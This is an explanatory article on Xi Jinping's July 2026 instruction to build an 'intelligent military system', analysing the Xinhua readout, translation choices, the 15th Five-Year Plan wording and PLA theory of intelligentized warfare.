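# Xi Jinping's July 2026 instruction to build an "intelligent military system"

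## What did Xi say on 30 July 2026, and was it an order?

On 30 July 2026 Xi Jinping told China's top leaders that the armed forces should make more use of unmanned and AI technologies and gradually build an "intelligent military system" (智能化军事体系), a whole force organized around artificial intelligence. The remark was one sentence in a longer talk on modernizing the military. Xinhua, the state news agency, published an official summary, or readout, the next day. Over the following days, foreign news organizations used that sentence as the basis for stories about a Chinese military AI drive, and some gave the drive a 2027 deadline.

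All the public evidence about the talk is official text or press reports based on it. Xinhua paraphrased Xi and published no transcript with the readout, so arguments about what he meant are largely about Xinhua's Chinese wording and how people have translated it.

### The party's army and the study session

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is China's armed forces as a whole, including the navy and air force. It answers to the Communist Party, which founded it in 1927, twenty-two years before the People's Republic existed. The party commands it through the Central Military Commission (CMC), which the Press Trust of India (PTI) report *Enhance use of AI to develop 'intelligent military': Xi tells PLA* (2026) calls "the overall high command of the PLA". Xi chairs the CMC and also heads the party as general secretary and the state as president. China Daily's *Xi* (2026) gives all three titles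 in its account of the July talk. He signs military orders as chairman of the CMC.

Xi spoke on 30 July to the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, most of whose members are civilians. The occasion was a group study session, at which a specialist lectures on a chosen subject, the members discuss it, and Xi then sets out the party line. The lecturer is an outside academic or a government expert, and the choice of subject can signal what the leadership thinks important, according to *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十四次集体学习时强调* (2026), a page on an earlier session from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The sessions are held a month or two apart, according to a Reuters report in The Star, *China's Xi calls for strong border defences ahead of PLA anniversary* (2024). July's session was the 27th since the present Politburo took office in October 2022, an average of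 about one every seven weeks.

Politburo sessions on military subjects are nearly routine in late July, so the timing is poor evidence of sudden urgency. The PLA marks its founding on 1 August, and the Politburo also held late-July sessions on military subjects in 2023 and 2024, the second of them on border, sea and air defenses. The July 2026 session was about modernizing national defense and the armed forces in general, rather than about AI. Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025) covers an earlier session, the Politburo's 20th, which was held on 25 April 2025 and devoted entirely to AI.

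### The readout, paragraph by paragraph

The Chinese readout is Xinhua's seven-paragraph *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十七次集体学习时强调 强化政治引领 深化创新发展 高质量推进国防和军队现代化* (2026). According to the headline, Xi stressed stronger political guidance, deeper innovation and "high-quality" modernization of defense at the 27th Politburo study session. The headline does not mention AI or drones.

According to the opening paragraph, the Politburo met on the afternoon of Thursday, 30 July, and Xi set out tasks for the 15th Five-Year Plan period (2026 to 2030). In that period the PLA is to reach its centenary goal on schedule and make "decisive progress" toward basically completing its modernization. The centenary goal is the set of targets the PLA is to meet by its hundredth anniversary in August 2027. The party has set 2035 as the date for basically completing modernization. Xinhua's English version, *Xi Focus* (2026), includes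 both goals but omits the five-year plan, so 2027 is the only future year it mentions.

The readout continues with holiday greetings to the PLA, the paramilitary People's Armed Police, civilian staff, reservists and the militia, followed by a short paragraph introducing the lecturer, Sun Zheng, of the CMC's strategic planning office. The CMC is the military's command body, so the Politburo was hearing from the people who write the PLA's plans. Xinhua reported that Sun "put forward suggestions" but did not say what they were, so the readout does not show whether the sentence on AI began as one of his proposals or was in Xi's text from the start.

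Xi began his remarks with the record since 2012, the year he took over the party. He credited the leadership with a new "three-step" strategy for the armed forces (the steps fall in 2027, 2035 and the middle of the century) and with making the PLA much more modern and more capable in real combat. He said it had done this while "struggling", preparing for war and building at the same time. China Daily translated "struggling" (斗争) as "carrying out operations", which sounds much more like warfare than the Chinese does. 斗争 is the party's ordinary word for struggle of any kind, including political struggle.

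Political loyalty comes next and gets more space than technology. Xi called it the foundation of the army and said it decides the direction of modernization. He wanted more instruction in party theory, further "rectification" of thinking, and a guarantee that the gun will forever obey the party's command. In the same paragraph, he called for continuing the fight against corruption, which has removed many senior officers, and for tighter supervision of major projects.

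Xi turned to combat only after that, saying that fighting capability remains the purpose of modernization and the standard for judging it. The sentence on unmanned technology, networks and the intelligent military system came next. He then asked for better integration of combat capabilities, testing and evaluation under realistic conditions, and solid training.

The last paragraph is about cooperation between the military and civilian sides of the state. Xi said defense modernization must take the path of an integrated national system of strategies and capabilities, and asked for clearer rules and a better division of labor between the armed forces and civilian authorities. He also said that central party and state departments, and local party committees and governments, "must" strongly support the building of national defense.

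Xinhua's English version moves combat and technology ahead of loyalty and corruption, directly after the lecture, and omits the civil-military paragraph. China Daily includes that paragraph and keeps loyalty first.

The sentence on technology has 36 Chinese characters, not counting punctuation, or about 4 percent of a readout of about 930. Loyalty and corruption take about 140 characters and civil-military cooperation about 150. Length is a crude measure, though, and the sentence's position also matters. Xi had just named combat capability as the test of everything else, and unmanned and intelligent technology was the first thing he asked for under that heading. James Char, a China security scholar at Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, noticed the priority given to high technology, but he told Reuters in *China's Xi urges deeper anti-graft fight in military, modernisation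 advance* (2026) that the leadership's foremost concern was who should be appointed to the CMC. Reuters' headline put corruption first.

### The sentence on technology

The sentence has three parts, each with its own verb. The table sets the Chinese beside a literal translation and two published English versions.

| Chinese | Literal translation | Xinhua | Reuters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 要加强无人智能技术军事应用 | must strengthen the military application of unmanned intelligent technologies | "enhancing military application of unmanned intelligent technologies" | "greater use of unmanned technologies" |
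| 深化网络信息体系建设运用 | deepen the building and use of the network information system | "advancing the development and application of the network information system" | "deeper use of cyber-information systems" |
| 逐步构建智能化军事体系 | step by step construct an intelligentized military system | "to gradually establish an intelligent military system" | "the establishment of an intelligent military system" |

The Chinese sentence opens with 要 ("must" or "should") and has no subject, so the reader has to infer who must act. It also has no conjunction joining its three phrases. Xinhua's translators added "to", which makes drones and networks the means and the intelligent system the end. That reading is sensible, since the broadest item comes last, but it is an interpretation. PTI used "and" instead. *Си Цзиньпин заявил о создании интеллектуализированной армии Китая* (2026), a Russian-language article from Azerbaijan's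 Zerkalo.az, quoted China Central Television without the network phrase, so drones and AI appeared with no stated link between them.

"Unmanned intelligent technologies" (无人智能技术) could be a single item, meaning drones and other crewless machines that have some ability to sense, decide or act by themselves. It could also mean unmanned technology and intelligent technology, which would include software that helps staff officers plan at headquarters. Zerkalo.az used both versions in one article, with an "and" in its opening line and none in the quotation. Written Chinese has a special comma for separating items in a list, and its absence here favors the single reading. This is not conclusive, because official Chinese sometimes omits that comma in lists. PTI wrote that unmanned technologies "broadly mean AI tools", which is wrong because a drone that a pilot steers by radio from the ground is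 unmanned but may contain no AI.

The "cyber" in Reuters' "cyber-information systems" translates 网络, which means "network" but is also used for "cyber" in words such as cybersecurity. The translation is defensible but misleading, because English readers will think of hacking or of units that attack computer networks. The PLA's network information system (网络信息体系) is the set of links, data and software that connects sensors, commanders and weapons. The official English version of Xi's report to the 2022 party congress used "network information system", and there is good reason to keep to it.

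The hardest word to translate is 智能化. 智能 means "intelligence" and is the second half of 人工智能, "artificial intelligence". The ending 化 marks a process of change, like "-ize" or "-ization" in English. Specialists therefore use the awkward but accurate "intelligentization". *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the RAND Corporation (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), treats it as the integration of AI into the PLA's operations and strategy. The Hudson Institute, which counted three uses of the word in Xi's 2022 report, defines it more narrowly as the use of weapons based on AI.

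Translators have often settled for "smart". In 2022 the Indian news site ThePrint quoted Xi on "the application of smart technologies", and the Government of Canada's *Chinese military innovation in emerging technologies*, quoting a Chinese defense text in English, adds "[sic, or intelligent]" after the same word. "Smart" describes devices such as guided bombs and telephones, and an army could buy many of these without changing how it commands or fights. In PLA usage 智能化 names a stage in the development of the whole force, after mechanization (engines and armor) and informatization (digital networks). The official translators chose "intelligent" this time, which loses the sense of process but keeps the connection with AI.

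The word "system" can also mislead. The Chinese term, 体系, means a structure made of many systems, so no single product could be one. On 4 August, Semafor's *China's military unveils AI system for coordinating air strikes* (2026) reported an "intelligent strike planning system" that helps commanders and pilots rank targets, and mentioned Xi's remarks a few lines below. The strike planning system is a single piece of software that might form part of an intelligent military system.

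### The date, and other misreadings

The most common mistake is to give 2027 as the deadline. The AI-generated summary of *China Accelerates AI Integration in Military Modernization*, an entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives the aim as an intelligent military system "by 2027". The Ukrainian outlet Censor.NET put the year in a headline, *Artificial intelligence and drones by 2027*. It also described Xi as addressing "the PRC's military leadership", when he was addressing the Politburo.

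The year in the readout applies to the centenary goal. The intelligent military system is to be built step by step (逐步), with no date given.

The two goals were easy to conflate. Censor.NET cited Bloomberg, whose report appears to have run in Malaysia as The Star's *Xi urges military to step up use of unmanned, AI technologies*. That article mentions Xi's "instructions" on AI in the same sentence as the 2027 anniversary and the "major progress" he wants by then. The sentence is accurate, but anyone who shortens it will probably produce the error. The goals also overlap, since the centenary goal includes greater use of advanced technology in war, as the South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping puts China's military focus back on toeing Communist Party line* explained in 2023. It is therefore fair to expect some drones and some AI by 2027, but not a force rebuilt around AI. In March 2026, some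 seventeen months before the anniversary, the Chinese military commentator Zhang Junshe told the Global Times reporter Guo (2026), in *国防支出首提"智能化",专家解读*, that the PLA had basically mechanized and had made important progress on informatization, while intelligentization had "just started" (刚刚起步).

The same mistake appeared in 2022, when ThePrint, relaying another outlet, reported that the PLA would be "fully automated and computerised by 2027". It does some harm because the Pentagon has said that China's leaders want a military able to win a war over Taiwan by that year. Giving the AI system the same date makes it look like part of a war timetable, which the July readout does not support.

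"Accelerate" is a subtler error. The word is in the title of the OECD entry, and Military Watch Magazine reported that Xi called for "accelerated" AI integration. But the Chinese term for speeding up, 加快, does not appear in the July readout, and Xinhua reported Xi as saying "gradually". Acceleration is still Chinese policy, since the party used 加快 about intelligentization in its October 2025 proposals for the five-year plan, which Guo quotes.

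Not every report dates the speech to 30 July. Reuters said Xi spoke on Friday, 31 July, the day Xinhua published its report. Other reports came out on 1 August or later, and none describes a second speech.

The headline wording many English readers will have seen seems to come from the South China Morning Post. The news aggregator Byoviral Pulse, in *Xi Urges Military to Step Up Use of Unmanned, AI Technologies* (2026), lists that paper's headline as "Xi urges Chinese armed forces to 'strengthen military application' of AI". The quoted phrase follows the Chinese verb closely, while Xinhua's English uses "enhancing". PTI used nearly the same words as the headline a day later and credited them to Xinhua. Both "strengthen" and "enhancing" are good translations, but the headline shortens "unmanned intelligent technologies" to "AI", which leaves out drones.

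### Was it an order?

Xi's 30 July instruction was not an order in the formal sense. His orders to the armed forces have a recognizable form, and GMT8 Press' *Central Military Commission Chairman Xi Jinping signs an order* (2026) describes one. In January 2026 Xi, as chairman of the CMC, signed an order that issued the "Regulations on Military Theoretical Work" and required officers to comply from 1 March. China Daily's article on the July session also reported another signed order, in which Xi awarded a first-class merit citation to Yang Yong, of the PLA's Troop 91548, for work in defense science and technology.

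Xi's sentence on the intelligent military system gave no military unit a task and set no quantities. Where Xinhua's Chinese text describes him presiding over the meeting, it identifies him only as general secretary of the party. He was speaking to politicians, and the only bodies he instructed by name were civilian.

The verbs in English reports are little help in deciding whether Xi gave an order, because even the state press uses "order" loosely. Zhao (2026), in *Xi*, wrote for China Daily in March that Xi had "ordered" the military to make the most of its political loyalty, describing a speech he had made to the armed forces' delegation at the annual legislature. Semafor's "called for" is more accurate.

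Still, "called for" can sound too weak. Xi commands the PLA, and when the general secretary uses 要, the party expects subordinates to carry out what he says, even if they must work out what that involves. "Instruction" is a fair word for this, provided it isn't taken to mean an order that a unit could carry out immediately. It sets a direction for the people who draft regulations, budgets and procurement plans, and its practical effect depends on what they write. Char told Reuters that he expected "substantial resources" to go into military capabilities, but Xinhua reported no sum.

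## How new was the instruction?

The phrase "intelligent military system" was nine months old when Xi used it on 30 July 2026. The party's Central Committee put it into its recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan in October 2025, and China's legislature adopted it with the plan in March 2026. Most of the rest of Xi's sentence is older. His report to the 2017 party congress included the network information system, and his 2022 report included unmanned intelligent forces. Of the ideas in the July sentence, only "gradually" is absent from all of these texts.

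Nearly all the sources for this history are official texts, which are good evidence of what the party decided to say and when, but not of what the PLA has built.

### The wording from 2017 to 2026

| Date | Official text | Key phrase | Literal translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | Xi's report to the 19th party congress | 加快军事智能化发展 | speed up the development of military intelligentization |
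| July 2019 | Defense white paper | 智能化战争初现端倪 | the first signs of intelligentized war are appearing |
| October 2020 | Recommendations for the 14th Five-Year Plan | 机械化信息化智能化融合发展 | integrated development of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization |
| October 2022 | Xi's report to the 20th party congress | 加快无人智能作战力量发展 | speed up the development of unmanned intelligent combat forces |
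| October 2025 | Recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan | 构建智能化军事体系 | construct an intelligentized military system |
| March 2026 | Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan | 构建智能化军事体系 | the same |
| July 2026 | Readout of the Politburo study session | 逐步构建智能化军事体系 | step by step construct an intelligentized military system |

Party congresses meet every five years, and the general secretary's report to each one sets policy for the next five. In his 2017 report, Xi promised to "speed up development of intelligent military", in China Daily's English. The same sentence also mentioned joint operations based on the network information system, so two of the three things he asked for in July 2026 had already appeared together almost nine years earlier. However, the 2017 phrase describes only a process, without specifying what the PLA would have at the end of it.

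Yatsuzuka (八塚, 2019), in *中国の国防白書 2019 と智能化戦争*, a commentary for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, compared China's defense white paper of July 2019 with the previous one, from 2015. In both, the Chinese government described war as changing ever faster into informatized war, and in 2019 it added that the first signs of intelligentized war could be seen. Yatsuzuka took the addition to mean that the PLA broadly agreed on the need to prepare for such a war. He doubted whether its officers had worked out how the new kind of war would differ from the old.

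The three-part formula came in October 2020, when the Central Committee told the PLA to develop mechanization, informatization and intelligentization together. Takagi (2022), in *Xi Jinping's Vision for Artificial Intelligence in the PLA*, treats the formula as an addition of the 2022 congress. It was new to congress reports, but the party had adopted it two years earlier. Takagi explains that the PLA no longer had to finish one stage before starting the next, and infers from this that parts of it had not yet been mechanized at all.

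Drones first appear in the series in 2022, when Xi told the congress that China would "speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities", in the English that Takagi quotes. In the next clause he called for coordinated work on the network information system. The official translators used "capabilities" for 作战力量, "combat forces". "Forces" is more concrete, since it suggests units with people and equipment.

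A phrase like this has consequences inside the PLA before anyone buys anything. The navy's newspaper, *People's Navy*, ran a series of articles to explain what Xi's words on unmanned forces implied, including Zhao and Su's *Dominating the Battlefield* (2024), which the US Naval War College translated. Officers study the wording, write about it and cite it to support their proposals, so small changes in it are worth taking seriously.

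### The plan that already contained the phrase

A five-year plan has two main stages. First, the Central Committee, a body of about two hundred full members that formally elects the Politburo, issues recommendations. The government then drafts an outline based on them, which the National People's Congress, China's legislature, adopts. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls the recommendations "highly authoritative" and says the outline is more detailed. The government submitted its draft of the current plan on 5 March 2026, and the congress adopted it at the end of a session that closed on 12 March, according to Nishanth P (2026), in *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to 'intelligentised' warfare*, an article for the defense publisher Janes.

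*New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* (Tang, 2026), an analysis first published by the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, compares the outline with the earlier plans of the Xi era. Tang lists an "intelligentized military system" among the items that appear for the first time, along with unmanned and intelligent warfare and the development of data resources.

The phrase appears in chapter 55 of the outline, under the heading of advanced combat capabilities. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English version from a project on Chinese legal reform, translates it as "develop an intelligent military system". The phrase had already appeared in the CPC Central Committee's *Recommendations of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2025), adopted on 23 October 2025 and made public five days later. The passages on combat capabilities and military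 governance have the same Chinese wording in the recommendations and the outline, so the government and the legislature added no detail to them.

They did add to the chapter on military-civilian cooperation. Tang suggests that the additions came from local governments and companies, and the original text mainly from the PLA. This is an inference, but it fits well with the unchanged passages on combat and governance.

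The wording was not new to Xi either. He headed the group that the Politburo set up in January 2025 to draft the recommendations. When he explained the draft to the Central Committee that October, he did not mention the intelligent military system. His one sentence on defense listed only that section's three headings: advanced combat power, military governance and the integrated national system of strategies and capabilities.

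The passage on combat capabilities has eight sentences. It begins with strategic deterrence, which in China's case rests mainly on nuclear missiles. The second sentence covers new kinds of forces, including unmanned intelligent forces and the means to counter an enemy's, as well as upgrades to conventional forces. The third covers the network information system, the development and use of data, and the intelligent military system. The rest cover logistics, weapons programs, personnel, military theory and training.

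In the plan, drones and the intelligent military system are in different sentences. The system appears alongside networks and data, which EUCLERA's "so as to" presents as the means of building it. The July sentence mentions drones together with the system and leaves out data. Most foreign coverage of Xi's talk was about drones and AI, which is a natural reading of that sentence. A reader who began with the plan would more likely picture an effort to link up the force and make its data usable. Sentence breaks are weak evidence, but the plan is the longer and more carefully drafted text.

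### What Xi changed in July

Xinhua's Chinese readout of the July session follows the plan closely. The session's subject, "high-quality" modernization of national defense and the armed forces, is half the title of the plan's defense part. The readout repeats word for word the plan's call for better integration of combat capabilities, its line about struggling, preparing for war and building at the same time, and its description of how military and civilian authorities should work together. The Politburo was in effect studying the defense part of a plan that was already in force.

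The July sentence on technology differs only slightly from the plan's, and most of the changes soften it. The plan calls for the PLA to "speed up" (加快) building unmanned intelligent combat forces. In July the PLA was to "strengthen" (加强) the military application of unmanned intelligent technologies, a looser phrase that could cover a research project as well as a drone unit. The July instruction also omitted the means of countering enemy drones and added that the intelligent military system should be constructed "gradually".

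There are at least two possible explanations for "gradually". Xi, or whoever drafted his remarks, may have wanted to discourage units from rushing to call everything intelligent. Or the word may not have been chosen deliberately, since Xinhua was condensing a long talk into a few paragraphs. The public record is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Either way, the July 2026 wording suggests a slower pace than the plan's wording did, contrary to the headlines about a new push.

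Xi's instruction gave the phrase more emphasis but not a higher formal rank, since remarks at a study session rank below both a Central Committee document and an outline adopted by the legislature. From the plan's eight sentences on combat capabilities, the readout kept unmanned technology, networks, the intelligent system, integration and training, and left out nuclear deterrence, logistics, personnel policy and military theory. This selection made it easier for officials to tell which parts of a very long plan the leadership cared about.

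### 2027, 2035 and the middle of the century

The PLA's target dates have changed twice in the Xi years. Earlier defense white papers had set mid-century as the date for basically completing its modernization. In 2017 Xi brought that forward to 2035 and made a world-class military the goal for mid-century. He also said that the PLA would be basically mechanized by 2020, with major progress in informatization. As the 2020 date ran out, the Central Committee's October recommendations introduced a new near-term goal for the PLA's centenary in 2027, alongside the three-part formula. The mid-century date has become less definite. Takagi noticed that in 2022 Xi named no year for a world-class military and said only that China would build one more quickly.

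English readers can easily confuse the two centenaries in the plan. The PLA's centenary is in August 2027. The "Second Centenary Goal" concerns the whole country and refers to the hundredth anniversary of the People's Republic in 2049. The PLA's mid-century target is associated with the 2049 centenary.

Most of what the PLA must have or be able to do by 2027 is secret. The centenary goal appears in the title of the plan's defense part, but nothing under that title defines it. The closest description is that the PLA is to develop the three "-izations" together and improve its "strategic capacity" to defend sovereignty, security and development interests. There is no list of ships, missiles or drones that an outsider could use to check progress. The party set the criteria and will also judge whether the PLA has met them, so if it announces in August 2027 that the PLA has met the goal, the announcement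 will reveal little. Foreign governments have linked the date to Taiwan, but they base that link on their own assessments, not on these texts.

The next key date for the intelligent military system is 2030, when the plan ends. In July Xi asked for "decisive progress" by then toward the 2035 target, and the plan uses the same words for the country's overall modernization. Neither Xi nor the plan specifies how much of the system should exist by 2030. The system's inclusion in the plan means that work on it should be under way between 2026 and 2030, but not that it must be finished by then.

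### From a phrase to a budget

A five-year plan contains no military budget. The defense part of this one sets only general aims for the PLA, with no figures or named projects. The part just before it, on national security, lists the places where the government will build gas storage and the coalfields where it will turn coal into oil and gas.

The detailed planning comes later and is mostly not public. For civilian tasks, ministries draw up specialized plans, break the main targets down into annual ones, and direct central government money first to the major tasks and projects that the plan names. The PLA does its own planning. In June 2020, for example, it held a training session for the whole force on carrying out the 13th Five-Year Plan and drawing up the 14th. Citing a 2022 article in the *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper, Tang says the cycle that is supposed to follow consists of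 requirements, planning, budgeting, execution and assessment. Someone in the PLA has to state a need, such as software that combines radar tracks from several services. Planners have to rank it against other needs and put it into a program, which then has to be funded in an annual budget. Only then can a unit or a procurement office place an order. Afterward, assessors are meant to report whether the result was useful.

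The leadership evidently thinks that this machinery works badly. The plan's passage on military governance includes reform of budget management, changes to procurement, closer supervision of major projects and a better system for evaluating what the PLA has built. Tang considers the decision to give these items their own section one of the plan's main novelties. He also argues that when successive plans repeat the same aims, past policies have fallen short. Xi raised the network information system in 2017, 2022 and 2026, so by that reasoning it remains unfinished. Repetition is only a rough guide, however, because party documents also repeat successful policies.

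Tang expects more from this plan than from earlier ones, partly because the leadership has issued binding regulations alongside it. He concedes, though, that every five-year plan contains objectives that nobody fully carries out.

The annual budget is the only part of the process with a public number. In March 2026 the government set defense spending for the year at about 1.9 trillion yuan (roughly $275 billion), some 7 percent more than in 2025. According to the headline of the *Global Times* article that quoted Zhang Junshe, intelligentization appeared for the first time in connection with defense spending. That was four months before Xi's July talk. No published line shows how much of the budget is for drones, networks or AI, so the total cannot confirm that the government has funded intelligentization.

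When Xi spoke to the military's delegates on 7 March, while the legislature was considering the draft plan, he stressed political loyalty rather than technology. The headline of Xinhua's report, *Xi stresses enhancing political loyalty in military to advance defense modernization* (2026), puts loyalty first.

### What the choice of subject signals

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) believes that the subjects of Politburo study sessions reveal the leadership's priorities. The session most relevant to AI was held in April 2025 and was the first on the subject since 2018, according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). The lecturer was Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University. In Xinhua's Chinese readout, Xi admitted to weaknesses in basic theory and key technologies and called for a concentrated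 effort on advanced chips and basic software. He also wanted companies to lead in turning research into products. His talk was about science and industry rather than the PLA. A session on the PLA fifteen months later included one sentence on AI. The Politburo has not yet announced a session specifically on military AI.

The term "intelligent" has gained ground only slowly in the late-July sessions before the PLA's anniversary. The 2023 session was about military governance, and its readout refers generally to a technological and military revolution but doesn't mention AI or drones. In 2024, as CSIS's *Xi Jinping Emphasized the Need to Strengthen our Sense of Responsibility* (2024) records, an officer from the CMC's Joint Staff Department lectured on border, sea and air defense, and Xi asked for an "intelligent and multi-dimensional control system" to watch over all three. The July 2026 phrase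 is broader because it covers the whole military.

The 2023 session is the most useful comparison because enough time has passed to see what followed. According to CSIS's *Xi Jinping Emphasized Comprehensively Strengthening Military Governance* (2023), Xi called for tighter supervision of military spending, better "strategic management" and a quicker response to the PLA's stated requirements. Two years later, the recommendations for the new plan had a separate section on military governance, which included strategic management and budget reform. The 2023 description of how military and civilian authorities should work together also went into the plan unchanged, and Xi used it again in July 2026.

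In 2023 the Politburo took up a subject before it became a heading in a five-year plan, but in July 2026 it took up a plan that the party had already written and the legislature had already passed. The July session is therefore weaker evidence of a change in policy than the 2023 session, and better evidence that the leadership wanted officials to carry out existing policy.

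## What does the PLA mean by an intelligent military system?

Neither Xi nor the five-year plan defines an intelligent military system. CSET's report *China's Military AI Roadblocks* found that the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized war, and that definitions of the term "remain purposefully vague". But officers and defense academics have written thousands of articles on the subject, which roughly describe a force in which AI links sensors, commanders and weapons, the software keeps learning, and people increasingly set rules for machines instead of directing each action. Many of these articles are essays in military newspapers, which show how officers imagine the future force but are poor evidence of what the PLA has today.

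### Mechanized, informatized and intelligentized war

Chinese military writers divide modern war into three stages, and Wang and colleagues explain how each builds on the one before. Mechanization gives the PLA weapons comparable in number and quality to those of other major militaries. Informatization links those weapons together and turns what they do and detect into digital data. A large modern force then produces more data than people can manage, so intelligentization uses AI to sort the data, speed up decisions and automate some of the weapons.

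For example, a mechanized artillery battery has self-propelled guns. In an informatized battery, a shared screen shows every gun's position and ammunition alongside the latest target reports. In an intelligentized one, software would rank the targets, match each to a gun and learn from the misses.

*The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization* (Chai and Hsieh, 2024), a study for Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research, describes what is supposed to decide the battle at each stage of warfare. In mechanized war it is massed firepower, and in informatized war it is the network, which multiplies the effect of the same people and weapons. In intelligentized war it is computing power. One Chinese writer cited in the study expects computing power to matter more than firepower, mobility and information combined. People, who have always fought with the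 help of machines, would become "designers" in the rear, storing their tactics in advance as algorithms and data for unmanned weapons to carry out.

The sequence has Marxist roots. Iida's *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, first published in Japanese in 2020, summarizes an argument by Li Minghai of the PLA's National Defense University that the way a society produces goods determines how it fights. In Li's version, farming societies fought with swords and spears, industrial ones fought with tanks and aircraft, and societies that rely on AI will fight intelligentized wars. A *PLA Daily* article of 24 October 2026 opens with Friedrich Engels's claim that technical advances, once armies use them, force changes in how they fight, often against their commanders' will. Writers who accept this view can assume that intelligentized war is coming and ask only who will be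 ready for it.

Much of intelligentization's appeal to the PLA is the prospect of being ready first. Elsa Kania, whose early studies of Chinese military writing Iida considers pioneering, wrote that the PLA hoped to overtake the United States, not merely equal it. Chai and Hsieh explain that the PLA had little chance of passing countries that started decades earlier in mature fields such as mechanical engineering and electronics, but in military AI every country was still near the beginning. For this reason, Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, then head of the CMC's science and technology commission, called intelligentization a rare strategic opportunity.

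The Chinese writers Iida surveyed disagreed about how different the new stage would be. A group at the National Defense University predicted "another major military revolution" on the scale of gunpowder or the steam engine. Two authors from the PLA's infantry college called intelligentized war "the highest form of informatized warfare". Li Dapeng of the Naval University of Engineering accepted that AI was a kind of information technology, and thought only its future progress would show whether it was revolutionary. Iida traced the disagreement to different guesses about how fast AI would improve.

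If AI only improves informatized war, the PLA can add it to its existing headquarters and units, but these may be unsuitable if AI starts a different kind of war. Iida expected a more concrete official policy if the two sides came to agree. The party has not settled the question in its later documents, and the instruction to develop all three "-izations" together makes it easy to leave open.

### Why a system and not a weapon

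PLA theorists see war as a confrontation between whole systems (体系对抗), each made up of sensors, headquarters, weapons, supplies and the links among them. A drone that finds a ship contributes nothing if it can't pass the position to a missile battery in time. According to a 2013 textbook by the PLA's Academy of Military Science, quoted by Iida, a force can use cyberattacks to paralyze the enemy's chain of command without destroying its weapons one by one.

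Wang and colleagues cite an article by two writers from an air defense brigade, who propose a method for assigning weapons to targets. Commanders would issue a list of targets in real time instead of deciding in advance which weapon will strike. Software would then compare the available weapons and the damage each could be expected to do, and assign the tasks. The article uses the terms for placing and dispatching an order, and the process resembles a taxi app matching passengers with drivers. No single missile or drone can provide this, because every weapon must report where it is and what it can do in a form the software can read. That is why Chinese writers emphasize the communications network so much.

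Buying equipment is therefore not enough, according to PLA writers. In *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先*, a *PLA Daily* commentary of 25 November, Zhang Xicheng (2026) complained that some units have received new equipment but still plan and command by old habits. Without shared data and trained people, he wrote, even the most advanced smart device is a "tech ornament" (科技摆件). He also warned that systems that stay in the laboratory or on display will not become fighting power, and wanted units to test them against a realistic opponent. A *PLA Daily* article of 1 October argues that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war through organization, tactics and command as well as technology.

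This view predates Xi's talk. On 21 June, more than a month earlier, an article in the same newspaper described building unmanned forces as a "systemic" reconstruction of technology, theory, organization and thinking.

### Three changes in how a force works

Sheng, Liang and Song (2026) set out the theory in more detail in *把握作战体系智能化演进特征*. The *PLA Daily* published their article on 12 November, fifteen weeks after Xi spoke. They write about the "combat system" (作战体系), which covers reconnaissance, command, strike and support, and never use Xi's broader phrase. Their article is a guide to the thinking around his instruction, but they do not present it as an interpretation of his words.

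They first explain why change is needed. AI has become good at recognizing images, planning routes and drafting plans, and rival powers are investing in it. Informatized networks now deliver more data than staff can process by hand, a problem that informatization itself cannot solve. Drone swarms add to the difficulty because they behave unpredictably, and a force that works from prepared plans struggles against them.

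The first change they describe is from preset to evolving capability. Armies have usually gone to war with abilities largely fixed before the fighting began. Sheng and colleagues want an army to improve during the war, with data collection, algorithm updates and simulation built into its daily running. If an enemy changed its jamming and the PLA's drones began to miss their targets, for example, the drones' records would go back for analysis, engineers or software would retrain the algorithm and test it in simulation, and the drones would receive the new version during the campaign. A *PLA Daily* article of 3 November similarly defines wartime evolution as the system analyzing the enemy in real time, absorbing combat experience and repairing its own weaknesses.

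Sheng and colleagues conclude that the longer a war lasts, the more it favors the side that evolves faster. This prediction is doubtful as it stands. A system that learns quickly can also learn quickly from false data planted by the enemy, a danger they mention. Long wars also use up missiles and drones, which better software cannot replace.

The paper also proposes moving command from central control to "rule empowerment" (规则赋能). In a traditional army, reports go up through a hierarchy of headquarters and orders come back down, which the paper argues is too slow. Commanders would instead do more of their work beforehand, by writing rules of engagement, limits on authority and procedures for cooperation. Large numbers of "micro decision centers" would then sense, decide and act within those rules at the same time. For example, a commander might specify an area, the permitted targets and a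 method of dividing them up, and each drone would work out its own part. The paper predicts that this would make the force faster and harder to disable, because it would no longer depend on one central node.

Such delegation may suit the PLA despite its preoccupation with obedience, because the authority would pass to rules that senior officers had written, and not necessarily to the judgment of junior officers.

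The remaining change is from human control to human-machine "symbiosis" (人机共生). Machines would process data and carry out the most dangerous attacks, while people would concentrate on strategy, risk and ethics. People are expected to move from approving each step to supervising, and perhaps eventually out of the loop, but they would still design the rules and have the final say.

The changes depend on one another but also conflict. People can only write useful rules for the machines if they know how the machines will behave, but if the machines keep learning, their behavior will change. Sheng and colleagues want every intelligent system to pass stability tests before the PLA uses it, but they do not explain how testing could keep up with software that changes during a battle.

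### Three stages of building it

Sheng and colleagues also divide the work of building the system into stages. Unlike the three kinds of war, these stages all fall within intelligentization.

| Stage | Role of AI | Structure of the force | Problem that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding AI (赋能增效) | An "enhancer" for particular tasks | Unchanged overall | The old structure limits what the new tools can do |
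| Rebuilding the system (体系重构) | A required part | Flatter command, groupings across domains, partial autonomy | The system delivers less than the force needs |
| Autonomous evolution (自主演进) | Senses, decides, coordinates and improves by itself | Adapts as it learns | Balancing autonomy against control |

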